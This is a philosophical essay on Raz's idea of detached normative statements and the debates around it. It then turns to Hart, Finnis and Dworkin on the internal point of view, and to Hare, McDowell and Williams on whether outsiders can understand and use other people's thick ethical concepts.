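A defender of the sociological reading could weaken the claim and say that the expert may be saying that a ban on the gadget *follows from* what Orthodox Jews believe. Cases in which nobody holds the belief don't refute this version, since something can follow from people's beliefs without their having noticed. Raz objects that this is still a statement about beliefs, whereas the man asked what he should do and the expert answered in the same terms. The objection seems right about what she says, but it is less decisive about what makes her statement true, which may yet be a fact about texts, authorities and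 what follows from them. When Hart came to accept that there were detached statements, he seems to have classed them with statements that describe how insiders see their rules. Carpentier thinks this misses Raz's point, because the detached speaker takes up the insiders' view in order to guide somebody and doesn't only describe it.

### "If you accept this, then…"

Raz also denied that detached statements are conditionals. The expert is not saying, "If you accept Orthodox Judaism, you mustn't open the umbrella."

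One reason he gave is grammatical. The expert's sentence has no "if" and has the same form as the rabbi's, and people can use the two in the same ways. If the rabbi said "You may open it" and the expert said "You mustn't", the man would have to work out which of them had the law right. Grammar is not a very strong reason by itself, since people often leave conditions unsaid. Someone giving directions says "You want the second left" without adding "if you want the station". McBride concedes roughly this, saying that anyone who finds a hidden "if" in a sentence must argue for it, but that the argument might succeed.

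McBride explains a more serious problem with the obvious conditional. Take "If you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought not to open the umbrella." The man does intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, so it follows that he ought not to open the umbrella, and not merely from the Orthodox point of view. The Catholic, who knows what he intends, would have to conclude that he really ought to leave it shut, which she doesn't believe. Worse, the man would have acquired a real obligation just by intending something. By the same reasoning, "If you intend to follow the Mafia's code, you ought to kill informers" would absurdly imply that every sincere mafioso has a real obligation to commit murder.

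McBride thinks a conditional with a different structure escapes this problem, and his proposal is one of the rival analyses that came later. Another candidate is "If Orthodox Judaism is right, you mustn't open it." The expert can agree with that, and since she thinks Orthodox Judaism is mistaken on this point, no unwanted conclusion follows. But she would be making a claim about what depends on what, which an advisor seldom needs to make. Landay reports that Raz compares detached statements with those a scientist makes on the assumption that some theory is valid. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to calculate where a satellite will be at noon writes down a position. She knows that Newton's theory is not strictly true, but she assumes it for the calculation without writing "if Newton was right" before each line.

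The Catholic's statement is also not an insincere committed statement. Raz called committed statements "ordinary moral statements about what ought to be done". If she were making one without believing it, she would be deceiving her friend about her own view of umbrellas, and he isn't deceived.

### As if the point of view were valid

On Raz's account, someone who makes a detached statement says what is the case from a certain point of view, as if that point of view were valid or on the assumption that it is, without endorsing it. The Catholic speaks as if Rabbinical law were binding and says what it would then require of her friend.

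The publisher's summary of *Practical Reason and Norms* describes some normative discourse as capable of truth "but with a diminished assertoric force". Assertoric force is what a speaker adds to a sentence by putting it forward as true. Someone who tells you "The door is locked" takes responsibility for its being locked, but an actor who says the same words on stage doesn't. The expert is between these two cases. She takes responsibility for getting Rabbinical law right, so her friend can complain if he learns that it allowed umbrellas all along, but she takes no responsibility for the law itself.

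This describes the phenomenon well but leaves open what she has asserted. As McBride points out, Raz admitted in *Practical Reason and Norms* that a detailed analysis was "impossible here". His wording also varied. In the vegetarian passage he wrote that he was not *saying* what a fellow vegetarian would say, which suggests that the same sentence states two different things. Elsewhere, as Mullins points out, he wrote that people who use normative terms normally *imply* that they accept the rules, which suggests that a detached speaker makes the same statement without that implication. Philosophers have since defended analyses of both kinds.

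Raz's "legal man", who believes in the whole of the law and makes no mistakes, might help to specify when a detached statement is true. "You must pay" would be true from the law's point of view if the legal man would believe it. This also explains how a detached statement can be true when no actual person believes it.

Landay objects that the legal man could not exist. The legal man has worked out all the consequences of the rules, but legal rules do not have a definite consequence for every case. Landay's example is *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, in which someone stole valuables from a passenger's cabin. Under the existing law, innkeepers were liable for thefts from their guests' rooms and railways were not liable for thefts from sleeping berths. No rule dealt with steamboat cabins. Landay argues that, before the court decided, even a perfect reasoner could not have deduced whether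 the law should treat a steamboat like an inn or like a train. Raz accepted that every legal system has gaps of this kind.

The objection shows that the legal man can't have an answer to everything, but Raz could let him have no answer where the law has none. If the law didn't settle who was liable for the steamboat theft, a lawyer who told the passenger "They have a duty to compensate you" was arguing for a result or guessing at one, not stating existing law. Landay anticipates a similar reply and says it would make the account partial at best. That may not matter much, since an account of how people state the law can reasonably leave out cases where there is no law to state. A legal system that contradicts itself is a harder case. If one statute requires what another forbids, and no rule determines which prevails, the legal man believes both, and it's hard to see how he could be perfectly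 rational.

### Reasoning at the dinner party

People can reason with detached statements, and Raz's vegetarian case shows how. Set out in full, the reasoning behind his remark runs:

1. You ought not to eat meat. (From the vegetarian point of view.)
2. This dish contains meat.
3. So you ought not to eat this dish. (From the vegetarian point of view.)

The reasoning is as good as it would be for a committed vegetarian, who would go through the same steps without the brackets. Line 2 is an ordinary statement of fact that the speaker vouches for, so if the dish turns out to be mushrooms, he was wrong. But line 1 is detached, and line 3 is detached too because it depends on line 1. The speaker can't drop the brackets and conclude that his friend really ought not to eat the dish, because that doesn't follow from anything he has said.

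The speaker might still think, on other grounds, that his friend ought not to eat the dish. Suppose the speaker believes that people ought to keep their promises, and the friend has promised his own daughter never to eat meat. The speaker can then use his belief about promises as a committed premise and draw a committed conclusion. But this second argument can fail without affecting the first. If the daughter has released her father from the promise, the speaker no longer has this ground for thinking that the father ought to refuse the dish, though it remains true that from the vegetarian point of view he ought not to eat it.

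The brackets also keep different points of view separate. The host's mother may believe that guests ought to eat whatever is on their plates. The speaker can tell his friend, "From your point of view you mustn't eat it, and from hers you must," without contradicting himself. If he left out the points of view, he would be saying that his friend both must and mustn't eat the dish.

Such an argument relies on the actual facts, whatever the people who hold the point of view believe. If the vegetarian is sure that the dish is lentils, he will say that he may eat it. The speaker, who saw the cook add bacon, will correctly say that from the vegetarian point of view he shouldn't. Raz built the same feature into the legal man, who holds the law's values but reasons from the actual facts.

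Someone who speaks from a point of view must treat its rules as more than reasons to be weighed against others. On Raz's theory in *Practical Reason and Norms*, a rule gives people a reason to do what it requires and also an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. A vegetarian who treats not eating meat as a rule doesn't ask each time whether a dish is tasty enough to justify eating it. So a companion who said, "From your point of view it's wrong, but it's delicious, so on balance you may," would no longer be speaking from the vegetarian's point of view by the end of the sentence, because taste is one of the considerations the rule excludes.

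### Why committed speech comes first

Raz held that detached statements are parasitic on committed ones, meaning that people can speak in a detached way only about what others say, or could say, with commitment. He did not mean that detached statements are improper or rarer, and in lawyers' offices and law schools they may well be the more common kind.

Detached statements depend on committed ones, but not the other way around. A village in which everyone believed in the same rules, and nobody had ever met an outsider, might have only committed statements. Its people could teach the rules to children, apply them and argue about them without ever speaking from a point of view they didn't share. A village with only detached statements is much harder to imagine. Everybody would say "You must" as if from the point of view of someone who believed it, but nobody would ever have held such a belief,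 so there would be no such point of view to speak from.

Detached statements may not require actual believers. A novelist can invent a religion with dietary laws, and her readers can argue about whether its priests may eat eels. The readers are making detached statements from a point of view that no one has ever held. They need an idea of what it would be to hold it, and they have one because they know what it is to hold some norm or other. So the parasitism claim is most plausible as a claim about normative speech as a whole, and doesn't require each body of rules to have living adherents.

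Raz also thought that our interest in a point of view depends partly on whether living people hold it, and he asked why we should be interested in one that nobody holds. Clients pay for advice about English law because English judges will apply it to them, and those judges generally speak as people who take the law to be binding. People are interested in Roman law and the novelist's religion for other reasons, but those interests are unusual, as Hart had noticed about dead legal systems.

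If lawyers' detached talk is of interest only because someone is committed to the law, then a legal system in which even the judges lacked that commitment would be strange and perhaps unstable. Whether judges have to believe in the law they apply, or need only accept it in Hart's thinner sense, became one of the main disputes between Hart and Raz.

### The same words in law and morals

Raz developed this account to defend a view of legal language that most positivists had rejected. Landay reconstructs the problem as Raz saw it. Raz's "sources thesis" is the positivist claim that what the law is depends on social facts and not on its merit. It seems to follow that "duty" means one thing in law and another in morals, because a legal duty can exist without moral merit. Many natural lawyers had argued in the opposite direction, that law must be inescapably moral because lawyers describe it with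 the same words that moralists use.

Both arguments depend on the unstated premise that anyone who uses "duty" in its moral sense to state what the law requires must be endorsing the law. The Catholic expert is a counterexample, because she doesn't endorse the religious law she is describing, yet she uses "mustn't" in exactly the sense her friend's rabbi does.

Raz could therefore offer positivists two theses about meaning that had seemed to belong to their opponents. The first is that words such as "right", "duty" and "ought" have the same sense in legal, moral and other normative statements. A positivist can accept this and still deny that legal duties are moral duties, because a lawyer can use "duty" in its full sense to state a legal duty from a point of view she thinks mistaken.

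The second thesis is that legal statements are normative in the same sense and in the same way as moral statements. Positivists might find this harder to accept, since "You have a duty to file this form" doesn't usually sound like a moral appeal. But on Raz's view, a speaker who is committed to the law makes a moral statement when she says this. If she isn't committed, her statement lacks that force, and so would a statement about morality that she made without commitment. An atheist can use moral language to tell a lapsed Calvinist what he ought to be doing on Sunday morning without endorsing Calvinism, just as a tax adviser can tell a client what he ought to file without endorsing tax law. The difference in force depends on whether a statement is committed or detached, and both kinds occur in law and in morals.

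This brings the two camps closer only in their views about language. A natural lawyer who thinks a sufficiently wicked statute isn't law still disagrees with Raz, who thinks it is. Landay, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, doubts that there was ever a problem to solve, since people use the same word in different ways all the time and seldom have to explain why.

Raz's proposal clears up one of Kelsen's odder doctrines, that nobody can consistently say that a norm is legally valid and morally invalid. For Kelsen, to call a norm valid is to say that people ought to obey it, and to call it morally invalid is to say that they ought not to. This puzzled Hart, because people say such things every day. Carpentier explains that, on Raz's account, they are making two different kinds of statement. Mullins's lawyer, who thinks the abortion law wicked, can tell her client, "You have an obligation not to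 provide the abortion, and it would be wrong to comply." The first half is detached and the second is committed, so she doesn't contradict herself, just as the dinner guest didn't when he said what his friend and the host's mother would each require.

A judge who sentenced a doctor under the same law would find it harder to say both "You had an obligation" and "You did right." If he means the first as a committed statement, then on Raz's account he has made a moral claim against the doctor and can't go on to say the second. Hart thought he could, because he denied that a judge who accepts the law has to think it morally binding.

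## Understanding, accepting and morally approving a rule (1978 to 1994)

A judge can understand a law without wanting anybody to follow it, and can want people to follow it without thinking it morally right. In 1961, Hart separated accepting a rule from morally approving of it. But his "internal" attitude still combined understanding a rule as a standard with wanting people to follow it.

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher whom Hart had taught, distinguished understanding a rule from accepting it in an appendix to *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, credits him with showing that Hart had conflated a cognitive element with a volitional one. Someone has the cognitive element if she understands that a pattern of behaviour is a standard that people can meet or fail to meet. She has the volitional element if she also wants people to meet it.

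When a man pushes into a queue at a bus stop, a commuter sees that he has jumped the queue and wants him to go to the back. An anthropologist who finds queues absurd sees just as clearly that he has jumped it. She can also tell that a woman who steps out to pick up her glove and steps back in has done nothing wrong. The anthropologist understands the rule, but she wouldn't mind if everyone rushed the door.

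If she writes "They think he should go to the back", she makes what MacCormick called a "hermeneutical" statement, which describes how the people who accept a rule see it. In his 1981 book on Hart, MacCormick wrote that a theorist should set aside her own commitments and portray rules as they are "in the eyes of those whose rules they are".

MacCormick also said more than Hart had about what the commuter wants. In passages that Finnis quotes, he described her as wanting queuing to be kept as a rule and supposing that other people want this too. Her preference usually depends on their continuing to want it. If the queue collapses, she may push with the rest without having changed her mind about queues. She also need not think that queuing is a moral duty.

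Finnis accepts MacCormick's distinction but worries that it might suggest that wanting is separate from reasoning. He holds that willing something means responding to what one takes to be reasons for it. The commuter wants people to queue because she thinks it fair that those who have waited longest get the seats. If the anthropologist understands that too, it is less obvious why she should not also want people to queue. She may think that fairness matters very little at bus stops, or that a scramble is more fun. But then she and the commuter disagree about the reasons as well as differing in what they want.

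### Understanding rules without ever having wanted one

The anthropologist doesn't care about this queue, but she has surely cared about other rules. She gets cross when someone cheats at cards, and she can use that experience to work out how the commuter feels. Could someone who had never wanted any rule upheld understand rules?

Kramer (2018), in *H.L.A. Hart*, discusses a "simulative point of view" alongside Hart's internal and external ones. The name suits Hart's teacher of Roman law, who reasons as a Roman jurist would while knowing that she isn't one. In some ways it is better than "detached", which could also describe a person who merely watches. But if outsiders understand rules by simulating acceptance, they presumably need some experience of acceptance to draw on, which a person who had never wanted any rule upheld would lack.

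But people learn a lot about experiences they have never had. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are the same colour as post boxes and that many people think red clashes with pink. Similarly, a man who had never cared about any rule might learn which acts draw criticism, which excuses work, and when people who are criticised say "fair enough". He might learn enough to judge new cases, such as the dropped glove.

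To judge new cases, though, he has to treat some answers as mistakes, including some of his own. In doing so he already holds himself to a standard, as children do when they correct "goed" to "went". So probably nobody could understand rules without keeping to some standard of his own. But the simulation argument seemed to require much more than this, since someone can care about getting answers right without ever having minded what other people did at a bus stop.

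### What Hart took from Raz

Hart accepted Raz's category of detached statements, alongside his own internal and external ones, in *Essays on Bentham* (1982) and again in the introduction to a 1983 collection of his essays. Carpentier describes the endorsement as somewhat reluctant, but it let Hart's theory account for speakers like the Roman law teacher.

Hart also moved towards Raz in his account of legal reasons. In *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons*, one of the 1982 essays, he argued that nobody can explain legal duty or legislative power without the idea of an authoritative legal reason. This is a consideration, such as a command or a statute, that the courts of a working legal system recognise as a special kind of reason for acting. Hart called such reasons peremptory and content-independent. A court that treats a parking statute this way doesn't first ask whether the ban is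 sensible, and it would treat a fishing statute the same way. Hart took the idea from Thomas Hobbes, but said he wouldn't have seen the importance of Hobbes's remarks without Raz's work on exclusionary reasons.

Hart still disputed Raz's account of the committed speaker. He thought that "duty" has different meanings in law and in morals, and that a judge can sincerely say someone has a legal duty without making any moral claim about him. In his view, saying that a man has a legal duty to do something means roughly that others may properly demand it of him under the law. He expected some contemporaries to object that talk of reasons would bring morality back into legal theory, and he thought they were wrong.

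### The judge who works for her salary

Suppose a judge orders a tenant to pay £900 in back rent and tells him, "You have a duty to pay." Like the judge Shapiro imagined, she applies the law only to collect her salary. She also thinks the tenancy laws are unjust.

On Raz's view, if she makes a committed statement, she is claiming that the tenant has a moral reason to pay. Her salary gives her a reason to apply the law, but she can't offer it to him as a reason to pay £900. She is telling him that he must pay whether or not it suits him, and Raz thought that only a moral reason could support such a demand. Since she doesn't believe that the tenant has one, she must be pretending.

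Raz offered Hart what Carpentier calls an olive branch. He distinguished *strong acceptance*, which is moral commitment to a norm, from *weak acceptance*, which is acceptance for one's own reasons, such as self-interest. A judge who applies the law for her salary accepts it weakly. But Raz classed weak acceptance as insincere commitment, so in his view she was still pretending to be morally committed.

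Hart accepted the distinction and rejected the charge of insincerity. He argued that judges decide cases as participants in a settled practice, not as independent moral agents. The practice requires every judge in the system to apply the laws that come from certain sources. The judge can sincerely take part for the money, because the reason she gives in court is the statute, not her salary. When she tells the tenant that he has a duty, she is telling him what the law allows the court to demand. Carpentier points out that this is more than Raz meant by weak acceptance. Hart's judge has to suppose that her colleagues share the practice, since it wouldn't exist otherwise.

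Whether the judge accepts the law depends on what she does when nobody is checking. Ehrenberg (2011), in *The Anarchist Official*, explains that Hart excluded fear of reprisal as a motive for acceptance because a person moved only by fear has no reason to comply once he is sure he won't be caught. Ehrenberg thinks a wish to keep one's job is different, because it can lead an official to treat the rule itself as a reason, if only as a means to an end. But a salary can work like a threat. If the judge would happily toss a coin whenever no higher court was likely to review the case, she is like Holmes's bad man. She accepts the law in Hart's sense if she treats applying it as the job she is paid for, even in cases no one will read.

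Theorists who explain behaviour as rational choice have found this difference difficult to explain. Michael Baurmann, in *Perspectives in Moral Science*, recalls once thinking that such theorists could explain rule-following only as a series of opportunistic decisions, and so could not explain acceptance. He later came to think the problem is more complex.

Wanting to be paid doesn't help a judge work out how to decide a hard case either. Ehrenberg makes the same point about threats, using a tennis match in which the players and umpire all take part out of fear. The umpire can apply the easy rules out of fear. When a rule needs interpreting, though, a threat to make him decide as he is told stops him from applying the rules at all, and a threat to make him decide correctly doesn't help him work out which decision is correct. A judge whose pay depends on deciding correctly is in the same position,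 and has to reason from the law as a more devoted colleague would.

If the tenant discovered years later why the judge did her job, he might think less of her, but it would be strange for him to say that she had lied to him about the £900. A congregation that found out its priest had never believed in God would have a much better case for saying that the priest had lied. This favours Hart, at least for orders to pay rent. Raz is more persuasive about criminal courts. Shapiro observes that a judge who calls an act wrong and finds someone guilty seems to be condemning it. If she tells a burglar that he has done something shameful while thinking that he hasn't, she is pretending, even though she is paid to say it.

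The tenant could also ask why he should care what judges have settled among themselves. Raz's judge has at least claimed, sincerely or not, that there is an answer, while Hart's judge can only repeat that this is the law and that the court will enforce it. Carpentier reports Michael Green's related objection that Hart never explained why officials should justify their decisions by appealing to this shared practice rather than to prudence or morality.

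### If every official spoke like the Catholic expert

Imagine a country in which all the officials talk about its law as Raz's Catholic expert talks about Rabbinical law. The judges, ministers and police say "You must pay", but only from the law's point of view, and none of them thinks that the law binds anyone. (This is a little easier to picture if AI systems fill some of the posts.)

Ehrenberg asks a similar question about anarchist officials. His anarchists believe that the law can't give people reasons to act, apart from prudential ones such as avoiding punishment. They may agree that murder is wrong, but they deny that a law against it adds anything except a penalty. Ehrenberg argues that if the courts would go on working under such officials, philosophers who make officials' endorsement essential to law need to amend their theories.

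The best reason to think that such a country would have no legal system is that its officials would have no accepted rule to be detached from. On Hart's theory, the rule of recognition exists only because officials accept it, and in this country none of them does. Hart made a similar point about insincere commands. A sadistic sergeant-major keeps giving a hopeless recruit orders, hoping he will fail and can be punished. Hart called such commands parasitic on normal ones, in which the speaker wants the act done. The detached officials do want the tenant to pay, so the comparison isn't exact, but their statements also seem to depend on somebody else making such statements in earnest.

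A legal system needs officials who do more than obey. The political philosopher Gregory Kavka described a government held together by a "net of fear", in which each official serves the ruler only because she fears what the others would do to her if she stopped. Kramer uses Kavka's case to suggest that fear could be a sufficient motive for officials. Ehrenberg replies on Hart's behalf that this would be a government but not a legal system, because it is Hart's gunman on a larger scale. But he thinks the reply would fail if officials who saw no reason to follow the law could still keep a legal system going.

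The best case for saying that a legal system could continue after all its judges stopped believing in it is one in which the change happens slowly. Suppose that a country's judges once believed in its law, and that each one who retires is replaced by an equally well-trained sceptic. The new judges reach the same decisions as the old ones, and a judge who ignores a statute is still reversed and reprimanded. It would be very odd to say that the country's law ended, and its tenants stopped owing rent, on the day the last believer retired.

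The slow change is persuasive because the sceptics go on correcting one another. When an appeal court tells a lower judge "You must apply the statute", and will fault her if she doesn't, its members are treating the statute as a standard for judges. That is acceptance in Hart's sense, even if they think that tenants have no moral reason to pay. They are detached about the tenants' duties but not about their colleagues' work. If they were detached about both, each would think that the law required something of the others but would not care whether they complied. They might go on deciding cases alike for a while out of habit, but they would no longer have a shared rule. Hart could therefore accept that the first kind of country has a legal system and deny that the second does.

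Raz would have more trouble with the first kind. In a passage that Ehrenberg quotes, he held that every legal system claims moral authority, meaning that it claims people are morally bound to do what it requires. If the sceptical judges keep their disbelief to themselves, they still make that claim, though insincerely, and the system counts as a legal system. If they begin every judgment with "Speaking only from the law's point of view", it is hard to say who is making the claim. Raz's account might then imply that a country could lose its legal system because its judges became more candid, which would be a strange result.

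Raz could answer that the claim is made in the official wording of statutes and court orders, whatever the judges say about themselves. Carpentier explains that Raz also thought law has authority in practice only if part of the population believes it is legitimate. Those believers might all be ordinary citizens. The country's law would then still exist, but the judges' own commitment would matter less than one might expect from Raz's view of committed speech.

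### Describing a practice without joining it

Unlike the anthropologist, who had only one queue to describe, Hart wanted to describe law in general. John Finnis and Ronald Dworkin both argued that he couldn't do this without making value judgements of his own.

Finnis grants that historians and detectives can describe other people's values without sharing them, and he thinks it would be "sheer folly" for them to mix in their own. But a general theorist has to decide which of the world's many practices to call law, and which of those to treat as typical. The participants can't settle this for him, because their concepts of law differ. He needs reasons for choosing one concept over another, and Finnis thinks those reasons depend on judgements about what is good for people.

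Finnis had applied this to the internal point of view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Hart hadn't ranked people's motives for accepting the law. Finnis argued that a theorist should treat as central the viewpoint of people who think there are good moral reasons to have law and to obey it, because they are the ones who would take the trouble to create and maintain a legal system. He thought the conformist and the careerist have diluted versions of that viewpoint. He later compared wicked laws to harmful medicines. Both are common, but someone who wants to know why people should make medicines won't learn much from the ones that make patients worse.

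One reply is that Hart didn't choose his concept for its merits. According to Kramer, he started from educated people's ordinary understanding of law and tried to work out what it presupposes and what follows from it. Finnis says the result was nonetheless a new and improved concept, which Hart explained partly by showing how law remedies the defects of a society without it. Finnis also cites Hart's 1983 introduction, where Hart accepted that some disputes in legal philosophy arise from different concepts that reflect different values, and that resolving them takes argument about the merits. Finnis admits it isn't entirely clear that Hart had the concept of law itself in mind.

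*Legal Positivism: Still Descriptive and Morally Neutral* (Marmor 2006) defends Hart differently. Marmor agrees that nobody can explain law without moral concepts, since people use law to deal with moral and political problems, and a theorist has to know what a practice is for. But he denies that understanding those concepts commits the theorist to any moral judgement. This seems right, though it doesn't quite answer Finnis, who was asking how a theorist selects what to describe. A theorist could select features of law because they make a great difference to people's lives, for better or worse. A rule of recognition, for example, helps a tyrant govern just as it helps a decent parliament. So Finnis has shown that the theorist must judge what is important, but not that he must judge what is morally good.

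Dworkin objected that legal argument requires taking part. *Law's Empire* (1986), as quoted in *The Internal/External Distinction and the Notion of a Practice in Legal Theory*, "takes up the internal, participants' point of view". He thought that to say what the law is on a disputed question, a lawyer has to find the principles that fit the settled law and give it the best moral justification. Anyone who says whether a steamboat company should be liable like an innkeeper or like a railway has joined the argument about which principles those are. Dworkin thought that legal philosophers join it too, because their theories are the most general part of a judge's reasoning.

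Hart replied in his *Postscript*, published in 1994, two years after his death, that he didn't see why the two projects should conflict. Even if judges everywhere settled questions of law by making moral judgements, a theorist could report this without making those judgements himself. "Description may still be description, even when what is described is an evaluation," he wrote. He said the same about his dispute with Raz, who held, as MacCormick had come to, that accepting the law involves believing that there are moral reasons to conform to it. If they were right, a neutral theorist could record this as another fact about participants.

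By then Dworkin had conceded that his description of legal philosophy was true only of questions about the sense of legal statements, though he warned that such questions were pervasive in work like Hart's. Hart found this warning perplexing. He thought that if judges use moral argument to decide what a legal statement means, a theorist can report that too.

This is a good reply on behalf of a theorist who wants to explain how judges argue. It is less helpful to a foreign lawyer whose client has lost his valuables on the steamboat and wants to know whether the company must pay. If Dworkin is right about how the local judges decide such cases, she could truthfully tell her client that they will look for the principle that best justifies the earlier decisions about inns and railways. But to answer his question she has to say which principle that is. She may not share the judges' views about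 what a carrier owes a sleeping passenger, but she has to be able to apply those views to a case that none of the judges has considered.

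## Observers of other people's ethical concepts (1952 to 1985)

Moral philosophers had been arguing since the 1950s about an outsider much like the foreign lawyer with a client on the steamboat. They asked what someone is doing when she uses words like "good", "rude" or "lewd" as other people use them, and how much of those people's outlook she needs to understand to apply the words correctly.

### "Good" in inverted commas

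R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an English moral philosopher, held that people who call something good are normally commending it, and that people who say "ought" are normally telling someone what to do. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he described an exception he called the "inverted commas" use, in which the speaker alludes to other people's value judgements without making one of his own. For example, a man who despises the local gentry may say that all the "best" families will be at the ball, meaning roughly "what they call the best families".

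Hare's reading would turn "You mustn't open it", said by Raz's Catholic expert, into a remark that opening umbrellas is one of the things Orthodox Jews say one mustn't do. Raz rejected that reading for law and religion, partly because the expert may be answering a question that no Orthodox Jew has considered. Hare had a partial defence. He thought that evaluative words usually also carry some descriptive meaning, which comes from the standards people apply. If the gentry reliably call families "best" when they are old, landed and discreet, the man can call a family who arrived yesterday one of the "best" before anyone has visited them, meaning that they meet the gentry's standard.

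This deals with unconsidered cases, but the man is still talking about the gentry, which was Raz's other complaint about such readings. The tone doesn't suit the Catholic expert either. People tend to put a word in inverted commas to distance themselves from it, often with a sneer, and the expert isn't sneering at Rabbinical law.

Hare later used a similar device for thick words. In 1958 the English philosopher Philippa Foot argued that anyone who admits that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also admit that it is rude, and so condemn it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, Hare replied in 1963 that the same reasoning would force anyone who admits that a man is German to call him a "kraut", and so to despise him. People who don't despise Germans use the neutral word "German". English has no neutral word for "rude", but Hare thought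 a speaker could make one by saying "rude" in a special tone or putting it in scare quotes. She would then be using the word only for its descriptive content, which isn't quite the same as reporting what other people call rude.

Hare's reply shows that people can avoid a word that expresses an attitude they reject, but not that the word fails to apply. Someone who hates the word "prune" may insist on "dried plum", but what she is holding is still a prune. A person who refuses to call anything lewd may likewise be declining to say something true. Williams later emphasized this possibility.

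### Why an observer might get the next case wrong

Both of Hare's devices need a description that the outsider can use without sharing the insiders' attitude, and Hare thought there always was one. As Williams summarises his analysis, someone who uses a thick word to condemn an act is saying that the act has a certain character and that "acts of that character one ought not to do". The description determines which acts the word covers, and the "ought not" adds the condemnation. Hare proposed a word, "doog", that would keep only the descriptive part of "good man".

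In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell, then teaching at Oxford, doubted that such words were always possible, and used kindness as an example. Suppose that on Monday a woman tells her brother bluntly that his novel isn't ready to send to publishers, and their friends call this kind. On Tuesday she tells a nervous colleague, just as bluntly, that the talk he is about to give isn't ready, and the same friends call this unkind. Someone who understands kindness sees that the brother has time to improve his novel, while the colleague can only panic. To someone who doesn't, the time available is one of many differences between the two conversations, and seems no more relevant than the day of the week.

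McDowell thought that no set of rules could replace this understanding. However subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, even to the person who wrote them. Yet children learn to recognise kindness from a few examples and some talk about why each one was kind. He explained this by saying that people who share a human nature and a way of life can learn, from so little teaching, to see new similarities between situations.

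He applied the point to outsiders in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes the main passage and sets out its premises. For kindness, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a descriptive feature settles by itself which acts are kind, and that people's admiration for kind acts is a separate addition.
2. Then an observer could learn to recognise the feature and predict which new acts people will call kind, without trying to understand why they admire them.
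3. But suppose that kind acts have nothing in common except what people see in them when they admire them.
4. Then an observer who doesn't see this has only a miscellany of past cases, and nothing in them tells her what to say about the next one.
5. So if kindness is like that, no descriptive feature settles by itself which acts are kind.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which McDowell didn't prove. He asked whether it was plausible that one could *always* separate the feature from the attitude, and expected his readers to say no. He needed only one serious moral concept for which this was impossible.

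McDowell said there "need be no difficulty" about an observer who predicts how people will use a word without sharing their admiration. He was arguing against the idea that she could do it "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". In a note to *Virtue and Reason*, he also allowed that someone outside a way of thinking can appreciate what it is like to be inside it, if it is close enough to one of her own. Koons (2001) takes McDowell to hold the stronger view that nobody can apply moral concepts competently without having the emotional responses that go with them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the note, which allows for outsiders who have never had the insiders' responses but have had similar ones.

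### Hare's hard-bitten man

Hare answered the argument in 1997. He imagined a hard-bitten man who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but doesn't esteem them. Hare thought this man could also predict that people would call someone kind if her qualities were only slightly different.

Blomberg points out that McDowell never said the man had to esteem kindness. Hare also assumed that the man could tell which qualities are "very like" the earlier ones, which is the ability in dispute. The woman's two blunt remarks, for example, were very like each other. Still, Blomberg thinks that both sides rely mostly on intuition, and that Hare has more to prove because he made a claim about every thick concept.

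McDowell also drew support from Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. McDowell took this to show that even in arithmetic, people apply a formula in the same way only because they already share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. Blomberg argues that this damages the argument about outsiders. If people need that shared sense even to add 2, then an observer who had found a descriptive feature for kindness might also go wrong at the next case, and step 2 would be false.

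Simon Blackburn, who shared Hare's view that moral judgements express attitudes, agreed with McDowell about some words. He saw no reason to expect everything people find funny to share a single feature, but he thought that "cruel" and "courageous" had a recognisable descriptive core. This seems right, and it suggests that outsiders will find some words much harder than others. An observer with no sense of humour would struggle to tell what other people find funny. With "courageous" she can start by looking for danger, though she will need more than that to distinguish courage from recklessness.

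An outside observer might also do better with more examples. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, networks that learn from cases rather than stated rules, show how someone could master a concept whose cases have no common description. Dancy was explaining how ordinary moral agents could learn such a concept, but an outsider might learn one the same way. McDowell's pupils see only a few kind acts, whereas an observer with a record of a million verdicts might predict the next one well without being able to say what the acts had in common or why anybody cared. Perhaps she would have found a descriptive pattern that no insider had in mind, much as people could recognise water before anyone knew it was H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McDowell has to rule out such patterns too, not only those that competent speakers could put into words.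 His argument is therefore more convincing about people who learn as children do than about every possible observer.

### An observer who sees the point

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams accepted McDowell's criticism of Hare and turned to the observer who succeeds in understanding other people's ethical concepts. He complained that McDowell had allowed for such an observer without drawing any consequences, and had ignored conflict between cultures and changes in outlook over time. He thought it telling that McDowell's example in a largely Aristotelian discussion of virtue was kindness, which isn't one of Aristotle's virtues.

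Suppose an anthropologist lives in a strict village where people call a wink across the church aisle lewd, but not a midwife's blunt talk about childbirth. After some months she can tell which new songs the villagers will call lewd, and she can argue with them about a doubtful one. She thinks their sexual morality is mistaken, and at home she never calls anything lewd. Williams thought such an observer could report how people use their concept, anticipate how they will use it, and even join in their discussions, though the concept "may not really be his".

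But Williams added that the observer must "grasp imaginatively" the concept's evaluative point, the interest or value that explains why the villagers group these acts together. She can't treat "lewd" as an odd way of sorting neutral facts about winks and songs.

Blomberg finds it unclear what this grasp amounts to. It has to require less than accepting the villagers' values, but more than having a neutral description that covers the same acts, since that is the description Hare wanted. The anthropologist could write in her notebook, "They want to keep desire out of public life." But a villager's wedding kiss expresses desire in public, and nobody calls it lewd. To see why, she has to consider the kiss as a villager would, probably with some help from her own sense of what is embarrassing or out of place. The note records what the villagers care about, but she can't work out from it alone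 which acts they would call lewd. So there does seem to be a kind of understanding between having a neutral description and sharing the villagers' values, though Williams didn't say much about it.

### Robertson is at Weeds

Williams asked whether the observer could call the insiders' judgements true. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. The headman says of a boy that he is F, where F stands for one of these concepts. If the observer agrees that the headman's statement is true, it seems she should be willing to say "The boy is F" herself. She isn't, because F is not her concept. So perhaps she can't call the statement true either.

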